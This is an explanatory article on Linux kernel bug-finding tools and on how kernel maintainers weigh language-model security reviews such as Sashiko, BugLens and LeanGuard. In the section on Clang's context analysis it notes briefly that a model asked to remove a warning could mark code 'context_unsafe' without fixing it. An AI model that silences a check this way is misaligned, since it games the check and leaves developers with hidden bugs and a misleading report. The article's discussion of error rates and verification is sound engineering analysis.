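The Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN) detects invalid memory accesses in the kernel, as Address Sanitizer did in Anthropic's Firefox tests. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)* (2023), KASAN's main debugging mode uses one byte of "shadow memory" to track every eight bytes of kernel memory. A shadow byte of 0 means code may use all eight bytes, and a number from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many. A negative number means it may use none, for instance because the kernel has freed them. The compiler inserts a check of the shadow byte before each memory access.

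The KASAN documentation includes a report from a test that deliberately writes one byte past the end of an object. The object's shadow bytes are fifteen 0s followed by a 3, so code may use 15 × 8 + 3 = 123 bytes, numbered 0 to 122, and the test wrote to byte 123. The kernel had set aside a 128-byte slot for the object, so without KASAN the write would have landed in unused space and done no visible harm.

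A KASAN report also shows the call chains that made the bad access, allocated the memory and, for a use-after-free, freed it. These can expose a wrong explanation of a bug. In Hu and colleagues' cache example, the model's explanation was that `cache_remove` had freed the entry. If that code ran in the kernel under KASAN, the report would show that `evict` itself freed it. KASAN's label for the error type is less reliable, because KASAN prints only the most probable type.

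KASAN checks only the accesses that a test actually performs. Its main mode also knows which bytes are in use but not which pointer ought to reach them. Consider this structure:

```c
struct config {
    int table[8];
    int owner;
};
```

If `table` has eight elements and `owner` follows it in the same structure, reading `table[8]` returns the value of `owner`. KASAN doesn't report the error, because every byte of the structure is valid. It can also miss accesses to freed memory. KASAN delays reuse of that memory so that accesses through old pointers reach bytes still marked as freed, but it misses them once the kernel reuses the memory. Two other KASAN modes, for Arm processors, give each allocation a random tag and store the same tag in its pointer, so an old pointer's tag usually won't match the reused memory's. One of these modes relies on special hardware and is fast enough for machines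 in everyday use.

### Data races

The Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer (KCSAN) tries to catch two threads using the same memory at the same time. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it occasionally picks a plain access, records the address in a "watchpoint" and makes the thread wait for a short, random time. If another thread accesses that address during the wait, and at least one of the two is writing, KCSAN reports both accesses. It also compares the value in memory before and after the wait, so it can detect that something changed the value even when it can't identify what did.

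KCSAN doesn't need to recognize a lock to avoid a false alarm about it. Models have trouble with improvised locks such as the `atomic_exchange` loop around `total`. If KCSAN pauses one thread during an update to `total`, the other stays in the loop and never reaches the variable. KCSAN's documentation contrasts this with the Kernel Thread Sanitizer, which works out the order of events from the kernel's synchronization rules. Any rule missing from that tool leads to many false positives.

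KCSAN aims to report no false positives, so its reports are strong evidence that a data race exists. A quiet run is much weaker evidence that none does. Suppose a race shows up in 3 of every 1,000 test runs. The chance that it stays hidden through 1,000 runs is

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A thousand runs without a failure barely rule out a race that rare, and busy servers may run the same code millions of times a day. The calculation also holds only if the test can trigger the race at all. The logoff flaw that o3 found in ksmbd requires two connections to one session, so a test that opens only one will never trigger it, however often it runs.

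### Lock order

Lockdep, the kernel's lock validator, can find a deadlock without triggering it. Molnar and van de Ven, in *Runtime locking correctness validator*, explain that it groups locks that follow the same rules into classes. For example, each inode, the kernel's record of a file, has its own lock, but all of these locks belong to one class. When a thread takes a lock of class B while holding one of class A, lockdep records that A comes before B. If another thread takes them in the opposite order an hour later, lockdep can report a possible deadlock even though the two threads never ran at the same time.

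If each thread's sequence of locks has occurred at least once, lockdep can prove that no combination or timing of those sequences will cause a deadlock. The Linux kernel documentation calls this a proof of locking correctness. It is a much stronger result than a KCSAN run that reports no races, but it doesn't cover sequences that haven't run, such as one in an error path that no test reaches.

Lock order alone does not reveal a missing lock. In the pool example, `expire_item` takes no lock, so lockdep has nothing to record. A developer can fix this by adding one line at the top of `unlink_item`:

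```c
lockdep_assert_held(&p->lock);
```

Lockdep will now warn the first time `expire_item` removes an item, even if only one thread is running. A person or a model reading the helper can also see from this line that its callers must hold the lock.

### Declaring which lock guards which data

Clang, one of the two main compilers for the kernel, can check some locking rules before anyone runs the code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Compiler-Based Context Analysis* describes the declarations that developers add. For the pool, they would look like this:

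```c
struct pool {
    struct mutex lock;
    struct list_head items __guarded_by(&lock);
    int count __guarded_by(&lock);
};

static void unlink_item(struct pool *p, struct item *it)
    __must_hold(&p->lock);
```

`find_item` also needs a `__must_hold` line, because it reads the list. The compiler should then accept `remove_item` and warn about `expire_item`. It should also warn about the code that locks pool `a` and removes an item from pool `b`, because the declaration requires the lock of the pool that the caller passes in. The compiler applies this rule to every call, whereas a model given the same rule in a prompt might fail to apply it or apply it incorrectly.

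Few kernel developers can currently simply turn on Clang's context analysis and trust the results. It requires Clang 22 or later, and developers normally enable it one module or directory at a time. The documentation advises against enabling it for the whole kernel because that produces many false positives. The analysis also does not support functions that take a lock only under some condition and later release it under the same condition, even though such code may be correct.

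Developers can turn off the compiler's lock check for a piece of code by marking it `context_unsafe`. A model asked to remove a warning could add the same marking without fixing the code. The compiler also can't detect when a declaration names the wrong lock, so it will accept code that takes that lock.

### Deadlocks that involve more than locks

Suppose thread A takes a mutex and then waits for thread B to signal that its work is done. If B needs the same mutex to finish, both wait forever. There is only one lock, so no thread has taken locks in the wrong order. Park (2026), in *[PATCH v19 01/40] dept*, argues that lockdep handles such cases poorly because it tracks only the order of locks. Park's dependency tracker, DEPT, instead records each wait and the event that should end it, and reports waits whose event can never happen.

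DEPT has found real problems. In March 2026, Kim reported that it could explain kernel bugs that fuzzing had exposed only as hung tasks (threads that had stopped making progress). Developers had left many of these bugs unresolved. But DEPT also produces false positives, and Kim found that real issues were easy to miss among the many reports. DEPT was still outside the official kernel in July 2026, when Park posted the nineteenth version of the patches. Park had marked the previous version as experimental and not yet suitable for automated testing.

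*DEPT (the dependency tracker) as AI review prompt?* (Yoo, May 2026) suggests writing down DEPT's rules as a prompt for a model, which would look for deadlocks by those rules and filter out false positives. Yoo thought that using a model only to filter DEPT's output would not be widely adopted, because someone would first have to build a special kernel and collect the reports. Kim agreed with the idea, but neither gave test results.

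The proposal might help models find more deadlocks, but it would give up DEPT's main advantage as a check on them. DEPT records waits that actually happened, but a model applying its rules has to work out from the source which waits can happen, and may make the same mistakes as before.

### BugLens: guiding a model through an analyzer's warnings

Other systems divide the work between a model and a conventional program. In BugLens, for example, a model sorts a kernel analyzer's real warnings from its false ones.

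Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, show how BugLens makes the model reason about a check. This is a simplified version of their example:

```c
void check(int mode, int skip, int x)
{
    if (skip)
        return;
    if (mode == 1)
        assert(x > 0 && x < 100);
    else if (mode == 2)
        assert(x > 0);
}

void caller(int mode, int skip, int x)
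{
    check(mode, skip, x);
    if (x <= 100 && !skip)
        use(x);
}
```

The model first works out that the program reaches `use(x)` when `x` is at most 100 and `skip` is zero. It then lists what each path through `check` guarantees.

| Path through `check` | Guarantee from `check` | Values that reach `use` |
|---|---|---|
| `skip` is set | none | none |
| `mode` is 1 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 99 |
| `mode` is 2 | 1 or more | 1 to 100 |
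| any other `mode` | none | 100 or less, including negative numbers |

If `use` treats `x` as an array index, the last row shows a bug. A model that noticed only a call to a function named `check` might have dismissed the warning.

The prompts also cover the difference between rejecting a bad value and correcting it, which models often miss. Suppose the code sets `u = v + 1`. If it stops with an error when `u` is negative, then `v` must be at least −1 in any code that runs after the check. If it instead raises a negative `u` to 0, `u` is safe, but `v` could still be less than −1, and a later use of `v` may be dangerous.

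On 251 warnings about Linux drivers, BugLens cut false positives from 227 to 9 and kept all 24 known flaws. An earlier, partly manual review of the same warnings had left 25 false positives and dismissed four real flaws, which the BugLens team found only by examining the warnings that BugLens kept. A flaw that both BugLens and the earlier review dismissed would therefore count as a correct dismissal, so BugLens's true recall may be below 100%.

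The gains also depended on the model. Li and colleagues took 120 warnings about sound drivers, 22 of which were real, and compared BugLens with just asking a model whether each warning was real.

| Model | Flaws missed, simple question | False positives, simple question | Flaws missed, BugLens | False positives, BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| o1 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 9 |
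| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 42 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 51 | 13 | 2 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BugLens removed nearly all the false positives but also dismissed more than half of the real flaws. The team chose o3-mini as its main model because it did best on this test, so o3-mini's figures probably overstate its accuracy. Without the detailed guidance, o3-mini missed 10 flaws instead of none. All of these models date from April 2025 or earlier.

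Li and colleagues traced the causes of ten remaining false positives. Five came from the static analyzer, which had followed the data incorrectly, and BugLens does not check the analyzer's data tracking. Four came from gaps in the model's understanding of C, hardware or kernel conventions, and one from a wrong guess by the model. The test covered only flaws in which user input reaches a sensitive operation, so it does not show whether the method would work for races.

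A tool's accuracy on a test set may not carry over to a whole kernel. *BugStone*, described in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), uses a model to turn one bug fix into a general rule, such as "check this function's result for NULL". An analyzer then finds every place the rule might apply, and the model judges each one. On a test set of known bugs, 92% of BugStone's reports were correct. In the kernel it flagged 22,568 places, and people confirmed 246 of a sample of 400, or about 62%.

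### A fuzzer that uses a model only for inputs

BugLens and BugStone still rely on the model to decide whether a flaw is real. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Breaking the Coupling*. Their kernel fuzzer, DCIGSE, runs two sequences of system calls (requests from a program to the kernel) at the same time. The researchers use the model to rewrite the sequences so that both are likely to touch the same kernel object, and they instruct it not to decide whether a race exists.

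The fuzzer runs each pair and looks for two threads accessing the same memory within a short time of each other, with at least one writing. It then replays the pair and delays the earlier access. If the other thread accesses the memory during the delay, the fuzzer has observed a data race. A bad suggestion from the model wastes computing time but cannot create a false report.

The researchers ran the fuzzer for 24 hours on each of eight parts of Linux 6.17. It confirmed 76 races with GPT-5.4 and 79 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 41 when it changed the inputs at random. Both models beat random changes in all eight parts. Two earlier race fuzzers found 19 and 11 races in the same time. GPT-5.4 cost $66 in total.

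In a separate three-week campaign, the fuzzer found 187 races. The researchers judged 59 harmful, and maintainers had confirmed 39 of those and fixed 15 by the time of the paper. The other 128 were real data races that appeared harmless. The fuzzer can prove that two accesses race, but someone still has to judge whether the race is harmful.

### Proving a simplified version of the code

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanGuard, a system designed to address models' tendency to declare code safe too readily. LeanGuard first lists the dangerous operations in a function and the checks that might protect them. A model may correct the list, but it can't add a check that isn't in the source. An ordinary program matches checks to operations, and the proof assistant Lean confirms that each operation has a match. LeanGuard then uses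 fixed rules to weigh Lean's result against the model's verdict.

Models had higher F1 scores with LeanGuard than without it in all 15 comparisons, which covered five types of flaw. The largest gain was on double frees. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with access to the whole project, caught 21% of the flawed functions without LeanGuard and 42% with it. By the paper's figures, that means 11 flaws and 1 false positive without LeanGuard, and 22 flaws and 6 false positives with it.

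A proof in Lean covers the list and the matches that other parts of the system have made, but not the C code itself. For writes to a buffer, the system may match a check to an operation because both mention the same buffer, so a check that mistakenly uses `>` where it needs `>=` could count as protection. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a verified result covers only the property they modeled, "not the absence of all vulnerabilities". The structured records that VERA checks have a similar limit, since a consistent record may still describe the code wrongly.

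### When every tool reports nothing

The bank account code would pass all of the kernel's tools, even though two threads can withdraw the same money and overdraw the account. KASAN would report nothing because each memory access is valid. KCSAN and Clang's context analysis would report nothing because each use of the balance happens under the lock. Lockdep and DEPT would find no deadlock because there is only one lock and no other kind of wait.

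KCSAN can catch this if a developer adds an assertion that no other thread may write to the balance while the function runs. It can then report a violation even though every access is under the lock. But a developer who knows to add that assertion has already recognized the danger.

None of these tools can confirm a model's claim that code has no flaws, because someone would first have to state every rule the code must follow. Context analysis comes closest for ordinary kernel code because it examines code that no test has run, but it covers only the locking rules that developers have declared. Formal proofs of correctness are possible for some software, such as seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Zhao and colleagues describe seL4 as a landmark that took a lot of effort.

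## How should a team use a model's security review?

Tools can confirm or refute only some of a model's claims, so a team has to decide which of its comments are worth someone's time. Linux kernel developers have argued about this in public since March 17, 2026, when Roman Gushchin announced that Sashiko was reviewing every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list. Their messages show how such reviews work in daily use, although many of the figures in them are one maintainer's impression.

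### Half of the bugs that people had missed

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line to the patch that names the change that introduced it. Gushchin used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs, without filtering out the hard ones. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* reports that Sashiko, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53% of them, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. The test dates from March, so a newer model might well score higher.

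Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, so the project's documentation describes Sashiko as "in some sense" above the human level. The comparison is unfair to people because a bug they catch before a patch goes in never gets a "Fixes:" line, and so never enters the test. The result shows how much Sashiko can add to human review, but not how well it would do as a replacement. However, Gushchin thought many of the bugs, such as tricky build failures, were very hard or impossible to spot by reading code.

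The evidence on false positives is much weaker. Gushchin's announcement gives no rate, but he had checked some reviews by hand and found Sashiko "rarely dead wrong", though it sometimes raised trivial points. People usually repeat a ceiling of about 20%, which rajacsp's blog post *Sashiko* describes as loosely measured. A proper measurement would need a set of patches known to have no bugs. Gushchin asked for one, but the memory-management maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes doubted that perfect patches exist.

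### A rate per review and a rate per comment

Andrew Morton, who collects memory-management patches and passes them to Linus Torvalds, made his own count in March by searching for emails in which he had mentioned Sashiko to a patch's author and looking at the replies.

| Author's reply | Emails |
|---|---|
| The patch needs changes | 22 |
| The patch needs no changes | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| No reply yet | 10 to 15 |

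In a few more cases the patch was fine but other code needed a change. Morton called this a really high hit rate. In his March 24 reply, Stoakes quoted the figures and calculated the rate as 22 out of 35, or about 63%. He pointed out that a review counted as a hit if even one of its comments was right. In his experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid.

The two rates can differ a great deal. Suppose each comment has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others.

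| Comments in the review | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 97% |

A review with five comments would nearly always count as a hit, but the code's author would still have to work through two or three wrong comments on average. The rate per review helps a developer decide whether to open the review, and the rate per comment shows how much work to expect after opening it.

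Morton's and Stoakes's figures are compatible. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, bexelbie (2026) extracted 466 findings from 204 memory-management reviews, about 2.3 per review. If half of the findings were right, somewhat under 80% of the reviews would contain at least one correct finding. That is between Stoakes's 63%, which counts every missing reply as a miss, and the 88% (22 of 25) that results from excluding missing replies. Morton's sample may also overstate Sashiko's accuracy, since it covers only reviews he chose to mention.

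### Must an author answer every comment?

On March 21, Morton wrote that he would not apply a set of patches "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted", and he planned to wait for versions that Sashiko could apply to its own copy of the kernel. Stoakes (2026) replied in the thread *mm/huge_memory*. He had just worked a 13-hour day revising three sets of patches, and two of the sets applied to the memory-management code but not to Sashiko's copy.

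Stoakes objected to the rule itself for several reasons. A newcomer might keep rewriting a patch to satisfy a hallucinated complaint, and reviewers would then have to undo the damage. Running the model again often raises new points, so an author may never finish addressing them. Some comments are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they matter, which adds work for people who already have too much. Pedro Falcato, another developer, found it almost insulting that a patch might need the AI's approval when it didn't strictly need a human maintainer's.

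Morton answered that the first rule is not to add bugs. He thought a 50% hit rate was "plenty high enough" to justify checking the output, even if checking meant merging less code, as long as that code had fewer bugs. Gushchin did not support requiring answers to every finding, because a model's output changes from run to run, but he thought it reasonable to require them for critical and high-severity findings. Stoakes proposed something similar, provided that maintainers decide and that checking a finding doesn't take too long.

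The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. Stoakes had started fixing bugs that Sashiko found in his own patches, and on April 7 he called language models "very good" at code review. By the end of March, Morton was describing Sashiko as mainly a tool for authors, who should ideally use it before sending a patch. On May 28, he knew of no team that had made it mandatory.

The developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, avoided much of this argument by running a trial. At first, Sashiko sent its reviews only to a patch's author and the maintainer. According to Theodore Ts'o, who maintains ext4, people were satisfied that the false positive rate was low enough, so they decided to copy the reviews to their whole mailing list.

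Kernel maintainers disagreed about how often Sashiko's findings were correct. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, estimated on May 16 that 80% to 90% of them were false positives, and had stopped reading them. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80% to 90% of those he saw were true, and that he trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews. Neither published a count. They maintain different parts of the kernel, so both could be roughly right. Gushchin had said that some subsystems had good prompts and others did not, and that what one subsystem accepts may be bad practice in another. A team should therefore measure the false-positive rate on its own code before relying on anyone else's estimate.

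Some complaints are about comments that may be correct but describe somebody else's bug. bexelbie used text patterns to sort the findings and classed 72% as about the patch itself, 12% as about its interaction with existing code, and 9% as about older bugs nearby. The older bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average. Gushchin was considering moving them to a database for maintainers, but worried that many would stay there forever.

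### From "AI slop" to real reports

Outside patch review, the kernel's security team also receives reports of flaws that people have found with AI. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a member of that team, told the journalist Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols in March 2026 that these reports had for months been obviously wrong "AI slop". About a month before the conversation, he said, "the world switched", and all open-source projects began to get good, real reports (quoted in Willison, 2026).

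Kroah-Hartman still considers the models unreliable. In a message to the mailing list for `drivers/staging`, a part of the kernel where newcomers learn by cleaning up simple code, he wrote that models are good at finding suspected security issues, but that at least a third of their results are "flat out wrong or harmful". *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches*, in Linux Pro Magazine, quotes this estimate, which is his best known. Kroah-Hartman (2026) linked to the message in early August when he announced that he would reject `drivers/staging` patches that people had made with language models.

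The slides for Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* give a lower error rate of a quarter for the "best" models, citing a message he wrote in July. He gives no counts for either figure, so the difference probably means little. Both are compatible with the shift he described in March. If two thirds of the reports are right, a maintainer can no longer dismiss them all, but still has to find the third that are wrong.

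He doesn't oppose the tools either. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* reports that his own AI-assisted fuzzing found real bugs in ksmbd. He bans AI patches in staging but makes an exception for security fixes if the submitter has tested the fix on the hardware the driver controls.

Patches that nobody has checked do much worse. In July, the maintainers of BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, complained about people who let an AI find a bug and write the patch, then submit it without much thought. *Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs* (2026) says three out of four such patches are wrong. It asks submitters to review them first and suggests asking another model whether the bug needs fixing.

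### The same flaw from several people

Even correct reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. When Torvalds announced a test version of Linux 7.1 in May, he called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*) because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. The list's members spent their time forwarding reports or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

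Willy Tarreau (2026) wrote new reporting rules for the kernel from discussions on the security list, and Jonathan Corbet, the documentation maintainer, accepted them into the kernel's documentation on May 12. The most unusual rule is that anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as public. Kernel developers normally handle serious flaws in private until a fix is ready, so that attackers don't learn of them first. But according to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered bug, often on the same day. An attacker with the same tools could find it too, so secrecy gives little protection. The reporter must still keep the reproducer out of public messages and offer it to maintainers privately.

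The document also requires reporters to name the exact version affected and confirm that nobody has fixed the bug since. Reports should be short, in plain text, and start with the important facts. They should describe what the bug permits without inventing theoretical consequences. Reporters should test the reproducer thoroughly, and if a tool can't produce one that works, the document advises seriously doubting the report. It also asks for a tested fix, on the grounds that many AI tools write code better than they evaluate it.

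Gushchin takes the opposite view of the models' abilities. In April, he guessed that they could write an acceptable patch for fewer than half of the issues Sashiko finds. Bai and colleagues' results on hard kernel bugs support him, as does the BPF maintainers' complaint. Asking for a fix still makes sense because the reporter has to understand the bug to write and test one, and the document allows for the possibility that the fix may be wrong.

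### Several models for each patch

The kernel's networking developers have dealt with more of this than most. Jakub Kicinski, one of their maintainers, noticed in April that models catch different kinds of bugs. He gave the example of DMA, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. Gemini easily found misuse of the kernel's DMA functions, while Claude, Codex and a Meta model missed it.

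A few days later, in the thread *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?* (Kharat, 2026), a contributor asked how to check patches before sending them. Kicinski advised individual contributors to use Mason's review prompts directly. He added that it would be ideal to run Sashiko on all three major models and then merge the results in another pass, but his own team couldn't afford that. An August 18 message, quoted by davidgerard in a social media post, describes the networking maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" but reports that Meta had since helped them run several leading models on each patch. Kicinski wrote that this eliminated some hallucinations.

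How a team combines the models matters as much as how many it runs. Suppose two models each find half of the flaws, independently of each other. If the team reviews everything either model reports, it will catch 75% of the flaws but have to sort through both sets of false positives. If it reviews only what both report, it will have far fewer false positives but catch only 25% of the flaws. Requiring agreement would also have discarded Gemini's DMA findings. A better use of the second model is to have it look for code that would refute each of the first one's findings, such as a caller that takes the lock.

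### What a review costs

Gushchin reported an average of about 3.5 million tokens per patch. At that rate, reviewing a set of nine patches, like the one Stoakes and Morton argued over, would take around 32 million tokens, or about 95 million with three models that each use as many. Each dollar that a provider charges per million tokens adds about $3.50 to the cost of reviewing one patch. Google pays for the main Sashiko service, so most kernel developers don't pay for these reviews, but another team would.

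Running a model on one's own machine avoids the bill but is slow. Gushchin tried it on his laptop and got perhaps a few hundred tokens per second from a reduced-quality model. At 300 tokens per second, 3.5 million tokens take more than three hours.

Checking the results also takes people's time. At ten minutes per finding, the 466 findings that bexelbie collected would take 78 hours to check, and if Stoakes's estimate is right, half of that time would go to wrong comments. Patch authors can usually check a comment faster than a maintainer who has never seen the code, which is a good reason to send reviews to authors first. Gushchin suggested copying maintainers only on serious concerns. A developer on one company's driver team told Kicinski (2026), in *net/mlx5e*, that the team has three AI tools review every change internally so that trivial mistakes are less likely to reach Kicinski.

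### What to ask of a report

A working reproducer is the best evidence that a flaw is real, and a team should ask for one whenever the model reports a bad index, a NULL pointer or a use of freed memory. Under the kernel's rules, a bug that nobody can reproduce is not a security bug. That is too strict for races, which can be real but very hard to trigger, as Lee found with CVE-2026-53264.

When there is no reproducer, the report should trace the path to the flaw in enough detail for somebody to check each step. For the pool of items with the unlocked `expire_item`, a short report could look like this:

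```text
Flaw:      expire_item() calls unlink_item() without p->lock.
Callers:   run_cleanup() is the only caller of expire_item().
           It does not take p->lock either.
Conflict:  remove_item() can change the same list at the same time.
Result:    a removed item can stay on the list.
Not shown: whether run_cleanup() can run while remove_item() does.
```

A maintainer can confirm or refute the second line with one search. The last line is also important because it separates what the model found in the code from what it assumed. A list of callers and what each one holds might also have exposed the error in the i915 report.

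Claims about locks and races should go to somebody who knows the subsystem, even if the trace looks complete. Gushchin considers complex locking one of the hardest areas for current models, and only a maintainer may know the rule that determines whether a claim is correct. For the pool, that person might know that `run_cleanup` runs only at shutdown, after every other thread has stopped. The race would then be impossible, and the team should record that rule beside the function so that the next review doesn't report the same race. KCSAN or lockdep can support the expert's judgment if a test reaches the code.

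A team that writes its own prompts should also give the model separate passes for different kinds of flaw, as Sashiko does. The team should fix the number of passes in advance and merge the findings before anybody reads them. Otherwise the author will get a new list after every run, as Stoakes feared.

### When the model reports nothing

In May, Kozlowski also objected to the "Reviewed-by" tags that Sashiko had been sending when it found no problems in a patch. Kernel reviewers use this tag to vouch for a change, and he argued that a tool cannot make such a statement. Konstantin Ryabitsev added that the tag carries responsibility for the code, and that other developers' tools send later questions to whoever gave it. Kroah-Hartman agreed and proposed an ordinary sentence with a link to the results instead. Gushchin stopped sending the tags.

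When a model reviews a patch and makes no comments, the chance that the patch contains a bug is usefully lower, but the patch isn't proven safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches contain a bug, and a model finds 53 of those bugs but also comments on 200 of the 900 sound patches. It leaves 747 patches without comments, and 47 of those contain a bug. A patch without comments therefore has about a 6% chance of containing a bug, compared with 10% before the review.

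A clean result probably lowers the chance of a lock or race flaw less than the chance of a bounds error, since lock and race flaws are harder for models to detect. A team can make a clean result more informative by having the model list the functions and callers it read and the kinds of flaw it looked for. If the list for a change to `unlink_item` omits `expire_item`, the reviewer can start by reading that function.
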